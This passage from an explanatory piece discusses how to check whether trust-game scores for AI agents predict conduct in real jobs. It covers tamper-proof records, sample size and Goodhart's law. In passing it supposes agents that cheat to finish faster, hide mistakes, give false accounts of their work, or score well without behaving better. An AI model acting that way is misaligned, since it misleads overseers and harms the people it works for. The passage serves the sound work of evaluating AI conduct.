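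A proper validation would score many models on the games and then follow them in real jobs, such as buying supplies or managing files. To validate the amount sent, researchers would check whether an agent paid reliable sellers and refused unreliable ones, because an agent could reach a high total by paying swindlers too. To validate the share returned, they would record whether the agent kept its commitments and reported its mistakes, especially when cheating would have finished the job faster. They would need records that the agent can't edit, since its own account may be false.

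The score should also predict conduct better than simpler information does, such as the model's general ability or its developer. Twenty models would be too few to measure this precisely. If the correlation in such a sample were 0.58, as it was between survey trust and returned wallets across countries, the true value could lie between about 0.2 and 0.8. Models from the same developer also resemble one another, which makes the effective sample even smaller.

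Researchers could get more data by testing several versions of the same model, as Kumar and colleagues did, and checking whether conduct changes when the score does. They would have to repeat the check once developers began training models to score well, because scores could then rise without a change in conduct (Goodhart's law).
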